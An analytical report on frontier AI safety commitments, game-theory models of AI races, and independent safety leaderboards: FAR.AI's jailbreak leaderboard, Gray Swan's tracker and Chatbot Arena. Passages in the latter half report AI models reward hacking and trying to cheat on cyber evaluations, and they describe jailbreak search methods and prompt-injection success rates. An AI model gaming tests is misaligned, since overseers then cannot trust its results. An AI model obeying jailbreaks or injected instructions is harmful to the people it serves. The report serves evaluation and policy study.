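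If every developer adopted this commitment, the assurance game would still have both its equilibria. In one, all developers would have convincing safety arguments and could show that they did, so each would have to keep up with the others. In the other, no developer would have such arguments, so the commitment would require nothing of them and they could all continue.

The remaining commitment is easier to apply. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything. To do this, Anthropic needs to know how well the safeguard works and what it costs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival would also need evidence of how much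 the monitoring catches.

Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these scenarios apply. In its update for version 3.1 (Anthropic, 2026), it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, it wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover. These statements give rivals some reason to hope that Anthropic would pause, but little they could use to calculate p.

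OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability. If another developer builds or releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

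To use it, OpenAI would need to know that a rival's system has reached High or Critical capability by OpenAI's own definitions, and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. A published capability score may help establish the first, if the rival used a similar test and tried hard enough to draw out the capability. The second is harder to establish, because a company that publishes nothing about its safeguards may still have good ones. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to consider public evidence of other companies' safeguards when it reviews the risk their models already create. A rival that publishes nothing could therefore look more reckless than it is, and unless OpenAI takes the word "rigorously" seriously, it could treat that silence as a reason to lower its own protections.

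In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, so these terms may change. Under the current terms, Anthropic can be required to do more when the news about its rivals is good, and OpenAI can be allowed to do less when the news about its rivals is bad. A wrong result about one company's model can therefore change how another company treats its own.

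## Models of an AI race: learning how capable rivals are

Competitors can also learn from a capability score how close the race is, which can change their behaviour in ways that company policies don't cover. A company that learns it is barely ahead might cut its safety work to stay there, while one that learns it is far ahead might take its time. In a game-theory model from 2013, openness about capabilities adds to the danger, but in a more general version from 2023, openness often reduces it.

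### A race that the highest score wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
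- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score in the race, so when µ is large, skill usually decides the winner.

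Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, from the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, the team chooses total safety.

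If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader wins, with a safety level of Δ/e or 1, whichever is lower.

Suppose two teams have e = 0.5 and µ = 2, and the leader's capability is 1.2. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 and accepts a 20% chance of disaster.

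If both teams publish accurate capability results and the rival turns out to be at 1.1, the leader can't stay at a safety level of 0.8. Its score there is 0.4, which the rival could beat by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.7 to the rival, while losing to a leader with a safety level of 0.8 would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the rival would cut. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the rival no longer gains by overtaking. To win from there, the rival would have to go just below 0.1, which would be worth just under 0.1, and losing would be worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The leader wins with an 80% chance of disaster, and both teams would have done better if neither had published.

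If the rival had been at 0.7 or below, publication would have made the leader perfectly safe. If the rival is equally likely to be anywhere below 1.2, publication makes this leader more careful two-thirds of the time. The average risk still rises slightly, from 20% to about 21%, because publication raises the risk so much when the race is close.

Averaging over the leader's capability as well, the formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

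| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More rivals usually make things worse. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the top row become 60%, 67% and 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues sum up their result as a warning that danger grows as teams know more. They acknowledge the exception in the bottom row, where µ and e are both low and public information can be safer than private. With private information, a team takes risks only if its own capability is low, so the winner is a risk-taker only when every team is weak. That is common when µ is small and rare when it is large. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

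Risk is lowest throughout in the left-hand column, where teams don't know their own capability, but publication policy can't do much to restore that situation. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to reality, because research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own models before release, so publishing the results moves them from the middle column to the right-hand one. In these examples, that changes the risk much less than when teams learn their own capability, and it doesn't always increase it. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise, though they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

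### When a small lead might not win

The leader in the example cut its safety so sharply because the team with the highest score wins the whole prize, even if it leads by only 1.001 to 1.000. This rewards risk-taking, so teams should be more careful if their expected payoff rises more gradually with their score. Hiding the scores has this effect, because a team that can't see its rivals' scores can't tell which safety cut would make it the winner, so each cut only slightly improves its chances. But luck in research would have the same effect without anyone hiding results. So would a market in which the runner-up still makes a good profit, and several companies do sell leading AI models at the same time.

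This objection applies to the claim that information makes racing worse, not to the broader worry about racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and cites the 2013 model for it. Whether a team cuts corners also depends on its motives. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* points out that a team may believe its values would fare better if its enemy won than if either side built an unsafe AI by accident. Such a team might decide that cutting corners isn't worth it.

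Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. They consider two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with the same capabilities, safety levels and enmity as before. A state whose score is ahead by some amount now wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The race's decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead improves a developer's chance of winning. When m is 0, both developers are equally likely to win, and as m approaches infinity, the model becomes the 2013 model. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 88% of the time when m is 20.

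In this model, states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has little to fear. But they compete harder if they learn that they are close, because a small cut in safety might decide the race. Which effect of disclosure is larger depends mainly on m. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, private information is the most dangerous arrangement until m reaches 6, and public information is the most dangerous above that.

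This is because close rivals who know each other's capabilities respond strongly to how much they gain by cutting safety, and a lower m reduces that gain. When capabilities are private, much of the risk comes from weak states that suspect they are behind. Their chances of winning change little at first as m falls, so they are slower to become careful.

A tie between rivals is still very dangerous at the crossover, even though public information may be no worse than private information on average there. Suppose two states are exactly tied and both know it. Cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4, and winning is worth es more than losing, so the expected gain is εmes/4. The expected loss is ε/2, since the state would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(em). With m = 6 and e = 0.9, that is a safety level of 0.37, or a 63% chance of disaster.

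In their Effective Altruism Forum summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that actors who know they are close in capability avoid a dangerous race to the bottom if development is even moderately uncertain. The tied case suggests this claim is too strong, because with e at 0.9, tied states choose total safety only if m is about 2.2 or less.

Openness can also add little or no risk at the other extreme, when the race is perfectly decisive. For the same µ and e, the 2013 formulas for that case give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public. With a larger µ, the risk there would be clearly higher with public information than with private.

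Whatever the states know, the risk also rises with the enmity between them and with the share of the risk that comes from the loser. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. The 2013 model sets the loser's share at zero, but a higher share probably suits AI better, since a company that comes second can still release a dangerous model.

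### Cold War races and advice on disclosure

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with historical cases. For close rivals with public information, they cite the space race. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite four months later. For close rivals with private information, they cite South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Their example of a wide, public gap is the one between the nuclear powers and most signatories of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where states such as Argentina and Brazil have chosen not to compete.

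Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build intercontinental missiles as their case of a wide but hidden gap. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. That is plausible for the early years, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning that it was ahead, so other motives must have mattered as well. Four chosen cases can illustrate the model's effects but can't test the model.

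The development of the atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed and success began to look likely, the Americans became more secretive and worked faster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that governments should find out how uncertain progress is before they encourage disclosure. Public knowledge of capabilities seems to help in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but private knowledge may be safer late in a race or in a well-established field. They also suggest offering weak laggards technology or payments to keep them from racing, and they warn that hype can do harm by making a race seem more decisive than it is. If losers can also cause disasters, Emery-Xu and colleagues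 would give more attention to the most capable actors and share safety knowledge with them. They ask readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

Applying this advice to AI requires an estimate of m, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as is much of the work at leading AI companies. But m is lower if rivals can easily overtake the leader, because a small advantage today is then a poor predictor of who will win.

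The calming effect also assumes that laggards give up when they should. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the condition. People did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%, although the experimenters had expected them to.

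In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead. The evidence for this second effect is weaker, because the effect depended on which variables the analysis included and disappeared among people who had just made an unsafe move themselves. Every player could see the other's progress, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment didn't test disclosure or a shared disaster. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a company will take fewer risks when it learns that it is far behind.

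### Christiano's case for sharing capability results

People other than developers also read capability results. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, defended publishing them. Christiano had helped start ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR. The group had just described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, but had not released transcripts or details of the agents it had built from these models. Speaking only for himself, Christiano thought the group should eventually share much more of this material.

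His main argument was that people who underestimate AI systems will prepare badly for them. A developer that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a cautious developer can fail if it wrongly assumes that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments need to know about dangerous capabilities to respond to them. Clear evidence also makes reckless positions harder to defend. He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

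Christiano concedes that publication has downsides. People who learn that models are stronger than they thought may invest more, and better tests may help researchers make faster progress. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the downsides.

He thinks the costs are small partly because earlier investment uses up easy improvements, which slows later progress. For AI agents, he guesses that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later. He also guesses that an extra day is worth at least twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will be paying attention. If it is worth exactly twice as much, the loss and the gain cancel out. If the later slowdown were only a quarter of a day, there would be a net loss of half a day at today's value. This part of the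 argument is fragile, because his own range for the later slowdown runs from 0 to 0.9 of a day.

His stronger reason is that the people pushing AI forward fastest already know roughly what models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. A clear consensus also affects government and company policies more than it affects the pace of research. The race models compare what rivals do with and without information, but they leave out outsiders, such as a regulator who might read the same result and require both rivals to be careful.

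Christiano was relaxed about speeding up AI agents partly because it seemed they might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. The reward hacking in METR's later test of GPT-5.4 suggests otherwise. This weakens his case that agents are a safe way to build AI, and it is another reason to publish careful tests of them.

### Scores with errors, and results about safety

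In both race models, public information means that every team knows every capability exactly, but real scores contain errors. Random error probably matters least, since a team with a rough estimate of the gap between itself and a rival is somewhere between having private and public information. Scores that are consistently too high or too low can do more damage.

In the earlier example, the leader has a capability of 1.2 and e is 0.5. If its rival is really at 0.8, the leader's safety level should be 0.8. But if the rival's AI model games the test, or the rival publishes only its best results, the rival may appear to be at 1.1. The leader then cuts its safety level to 0.2, which also hurts the rival, whose expected payoff from losing falls from 0.4 to 0.1. So a laggard in this race model has no reason to exaggerate its capability, though real companies do, because they also have customers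 and investors to impress.

The models also assume that published results reveal capability but not safety. In the earlier example of rivals at 1.2 and 1.1, if both committed to total safety, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1 and the rival's from 0.1 to 0.5. But the rival could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.9, for a payoff of almost 0.9. Unlike a player in the assurance game, it is tempted to cheat even when it expects the leader to keep the agreement. Published safety results could help sustain the agreement, but only if the leader sees the cut in time to respond.

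In both race models, each team chooses its safety level only once, so neither can address timing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop developing for good. If news that one has stopped reaches the other too slowly, there can be an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. Faster news doesn't always help, because when the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

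*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up or slow down freely while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose that rate is half the firms' top speed, and that a new model stays secret for six months before release. If the firms have an understanding that they will go no faster than safety research, one that breaks it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, firms hold back only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator such as METR. If the risk is too low, though, firms race regardless of how open they are.

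Many safety tests also reveal capability. When a developer reports that its model can break into computer networks, it alerts regulators to a danger but also shows rivals how strong the model is. Rivals learn much less about who is ahead from tests of how a model tends to behave, so developers can publish those results with less risk of speeding up the race.

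## Independent safety leaderboards: what a pass under equal conditions supports

Tests of a model's safeguards measure how hard it is to make the model do something it should refuse. Developers mostly test their own models in their own ways, so readers can't compare the results. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a shared benchmark of jailbreaks (techniques that get a model past its safeguards). Version 0.5 keeps the models anonymous, so buyers can use it to see how the industry is doing but can't tell which models to avoid.

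In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published named results for the leading models of four developers, which it had tested under nearly equal conditions.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from 67 jailbreak components, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker on the team put together another 500, favouring components that tend to work.

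They tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so they filtered the attacks in three stages. To pass, an attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then at least half of 24 new ones, and finally at least 75% of all 72. An attack that passed all three stages in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

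| Model | Developer | Found in 1,000 random attacks | Found in 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |

The conditions differed slightly. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level in the first stage, while the other two ran at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the models that passed at a disadvantage. Gemini's answers had a much lower length limit, but it may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of them.

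Grok 4.5, the worst model overall, did as well as the best in biology, where none of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for it. But the automated graders that decided whether an attack had worked were weakest in biology. When the testers checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including a third of those in biology.

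If the graders missed a third of every biology attack's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% bar. The problem can't be quite that bad, because the testers confirmed ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. The misses probably cluster in certain kinds of answer. Still, "none found" is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed only 11% of successes.

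### What "none found" justifies

Suppose a share p of the random attacks in FAR.AI's pool would work on Fable 5. If the 1,000 attacks were independent draws, the chance that all of them would fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. Any higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time, so zero successes puts p below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three because, for large samples, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

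Luck can't explain the gap between the models. If Fable 5 had Gemini's rate of 1.8%, the chance of 1,000 straight failures would be less than one in a million.

But a bound of 0.3% still allows up to 300,000 working attacks among 100 million combinations. The draws weren't fully independent either, because the testers spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies. Each strategy got about 43 draws, and after 43 failures in a row its success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The bound also covers only jailbreaks that the test would recognise. If the filters and graders recognise only half of the working ones, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

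FAR.AI observed no successes and uses the rule of three to put an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 333 candidates on average, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost $14,200. They describe this as the least an attacker would have to spend, but it is a lower bound on the average cost. At the same rate, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100 candidates, for less than a third of the money.

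The analysis so far applies to an attacker who picks at random from one pool, but skill makes a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. The expert's 500 failed attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore probably better evidence than the 1,000 random failures. But one person chose those 500, and no formula can predict what another expert would have chosen.

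FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to revise each new attempt. The chance of success can therefore rise from one trial to the next. The rule of three assumes that it stays the same, so it puts no limit on how well such an attacker would do. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, likewise presents the test as a minimum that any deployed model should meet.

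OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 also got through FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks without a universal jailbreak, yet UK AISI's expert testers had found one for malicious cyber requests. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before FAR.AI's test. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies reports that its testers had got past the safeguards of every frontier model they tried. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, so better safeguards had made attacks much slower but had not stopped them.

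A regulator should therefore draw different conclusions about different properties. The illustrative regulator starts at a probability of 0.5 that a model has the property and permits release at 0.8. If the property is "fewer than 1% of random attacks from this pool work", a model without it would pass by luck at most 0.004% of the time, leaving aside the graders' errors. After a pass, the regulator is almost certain that the model has the property.

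If the property is "withstands a determined attacker", a model without it might pass half the time. Four of the seven models that FAR.AI tested passed, including two older ones, and UK AISI's record suggests that few if any of them have this property. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so a pass raises the regulator's probability from 0.5 to only 0.66. Given UK AISI's record, a prior of 0.1 would be more reasonable, and a pass would raise it to just 0.17.

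Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, responded that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security". That is fair, and it applies equally to the models that passed. An incomplete test can still prove that a model has a weakness, because finding a single universal jailbreak is enough.

Google could make a stronger objection, that FAR.AI didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate enough to help anyone. Timm and colleagues cite recent research showing that jailbreaks no longer make capable models much less useful, and argue that accuracy is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. SpaceXAI doesn't seem to have responded publicly.

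### One threshold for buyers, rivals and regulators

A pass under equal conditions means the same thing for every model, and readers know that other readers can see this. When each developer designs its own test, "passed" can mean something different for every model, and each reader has to guess how other readers will adjust for those differences.

FAR.AI also published a threshold, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily found combination of its listed techniques can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The defences needed to meet it are public, and several developers already use them in their products, so a developer that fails can't easily claim that the standard is too hard to meet.

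The standard gives people who might have picked different cut-offs an obvious one to share. If a government refused to buy models that fail it, developers could predict from the published results which models would be rejected. Developers could also use the standard in promises to one another, such as "we will keep our safeguards at this level if every competitor does", because each could check whether the others had kept their promises.

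The search cost is harder to use as a threshold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 at $24, apparently the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The full report estimates that finding the first one would cost an attacker $206 if they screen candidates cheaply before testing them in full, and $954 if they don't.

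For Gemini's cyber safeguards, these last two figures are $581 and $6,200. FAR.AI calls safeguards moderate between $500 and $5,000 and strong above that, so Gemini's rating is moderate or strong depending on which attacker the regulator has in mind. The models rank in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the costs are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe enough.

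Developers' own policies also give them reason to read competitors' results. Anthropic has pledged to match competitors' better safeguards, and falling behind on the leaderboard could be a sign that this pledge might apply. But the leaderboard scores whole systems, so it can't show which safeguard made the difference.

A public failure by Grok or Gemini might also help OpenAI invoke the clause that lets it lower its own requirements. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the results this way.

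There is also little sign that anyone has adopted the standard. FAR.AI's announcement suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, use the results to decide where to spend limited testing budgets, and refer to it in international talks, but it names no government that has done so. There is a need for such a standard, since Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' own safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Gleave argues that the results show voluntary commitments are inadequate and that someone outside the companies must impose standards.

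A regulator would have to apply the threshold to every capable model to get most of the benefit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker who meets a refusal from one model can try another. Fable 5's safeguards therefore protect the public mainly by blocking help that attackers can't get from less well-guarded models. Attackers can also use the leaderboard to choose which model to try first. FAR.AI gave the developers the full report before publication and left the details of the successful attacks out of the public version, but it couldn't hide the ranking without defeating the leaderboard's purpose.

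### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

FAR.AI's standard covers one kind of failure. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, and another measures indirect prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, such as a web page.

According to iAfrica, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest reported rate, 62.8%. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best on prompt injection, where attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%.

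A buyer who trusted Google's models in general because of the prompt-injection results could therefore make a serious mistake. However, the comparison is between different models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older and lighter line than Argon. It shows that a good result for one model on one test doesn't carry over to a different model from the same company on a different test. Showing that it doesn't carry over between tests of the same model would require a poor reward-hacking score for Argon.

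Other developers' results were more consistent across the two tests. Claude models came close behind Google's on prompt injection and also did well on reward hacking. Fakti.bg reports that prompt injection worked on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, and Moonshot's models were also among the worst for reward hacking. Good results on the two tests may often go together, but Google's results are reason enough to check each one separately.

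The press reports omit the number of runs used to calculate these rates. If Gray Swan had run each of the 25 scenarios once, one instance of reward hacking would have given a rate of 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies that it ran the scenarios more than once. With five runs of each, 0.8% would be one instance in 125 runs.

Repeating a scenario doesn't test a model in new situations, though. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The gap between those models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for that. Low rates here also don't rule out cheating elsewhere. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI saw all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested try to cheat on cyber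 evaluations.

The prompt-injection rates depend on how many times the attacker tries. If each attack has the same independent chance of success, a 2.3% success rate within 15 attacks rises to about 14% within 100 and 79% within 1,000. Attackers who learn from earlier attempts would succeed more often.

In a 2025 competition that Gray Swan organised and UK AISI hosted, a single attempt got the models to break their rules in 20% to 60% of cases, and ten attempts nearly always did, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. In a later contest, described on Gray Swan's *Latest News* page in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. A low rate in the tracker is therefore a good reason to prefer one model to another, but it does little to justify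 letting that model act unsupervised on material that strangers can edit.

### Whether the testers are independent

A tester can be independent of a developer in some ways but still rely on it for money, access to the model, or permission to publish.

Gray Swan says in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* that it funds its own public evaluations and keeps editorial control over the conclusions. But it also does business with the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises tests that developers use to measure risk before release, and Gray Swan lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its security platform. Models from those two companies took the top seven places for reward hacking. That isn't evidence of favouritism, since the best developers may also buy the most testing, but the ranking alone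 isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

To rely on a tester's report about one of the tester's own customers, the regulator in this example would need to be about 95% sure that the tester would publish a failure.

Gray Swan's work with Nvidia raises a different problem. The two companies developed 12 new benchmarks together, bringing the tracker's total to 17, according to Fakti.bg, so Nvidia helped write most of the tests on which Gray Swan ranks Nvidia's models. Nemotron's last place on prompt injection suggests that Gray Swan isn't shielding its partner. But Nvidia may know more than its competitors about what the new tests contain, and it could train future models to do well on them. A sudden improvement in its scores would be harder to interpret than the same improvement by a company that had no part in the tests.

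FAR.AI also has ties to developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave state that FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many frontier developers, and complain that non-disclosure agreements keep researchers from publishing the weaknesses they find. FAR.AI didn't need special access for the leaderboard because it used the programming interfaces that developers sell to customers. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies and that legal protection for such research is uncertain. A developer that disliked the results might be able to block the testers' access.

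Outside testers working under these arrangements are still freer than many others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) called the external reviews that companies had commissioned or shared "far from independent".

Readers can rely less on a tester's motives if someone else can repeat the work. FAR.AI offers the full report, including details it removed from the public version, to governments, developers and established security researchers who ask for it. A separate ranking gives its results some support. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), from F5, a company that sells security products, ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on security that August. F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a model will fail because an earlier version did.

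FAR.AI could test at its own pace because the models were already released. Testers who work before release are under more pressure, and some told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release has to rely on those hurried tests, because the leaderboard result comes only after release.

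## Chatbot Arena and ARC-AGI-3: choosing which result to announce

FAR.AI published a result for every model on its leaderboard, whether or not the developer liked it. Chatbot Arena, an older and better-known leaderboard, let developers test unreleased models privately and then choose which one to release under its own name. The published scores were real, but readers couldn't tell how many other scores a developer had seen before choosing.

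### How votes become a ranking

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. By spring 2025 they had cast about three million votes.

Models face different opponents, so a plain win rate would favour a model that had met weak ones. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each model i a strength βᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at

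1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Chatbot Arena estimates the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes against its rival, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51%.

Each score has random error because it is based on a limited number of votes. For a model facing opponents of similar strength, the standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

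### Meta's private variants before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's public data leaves out private tests, so they also collected 5,864 match-ups from the live site between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had made them. They used the answers to attribute 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

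These counts are approximate, since models sometimes misidentify themselves. The researchers couldn't see the private models' scores, so nobody outside Arena and Meta knows how much Meta gained from its 27 attempts. Soon after those attempts, Meta released Llama 4, and one version took second place on the leaderboard.

That version was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this model to appeal to human voters. They released more than 2,000 of the model's match-ups for inspection and added the downloadable version of Maverick as a separate entry. Readers who had downloaded Maverick because of the second-place ranking had relied on a different model's score.

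To show how private testing can raise a developer's best score, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants have an average score of 1200. They drew the variants' scores at random from a normal distribution, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants. With ten variants, the best scored about 100 points above the average.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the live leaderboard with models from the developer Cohere, where several of them worked. They entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

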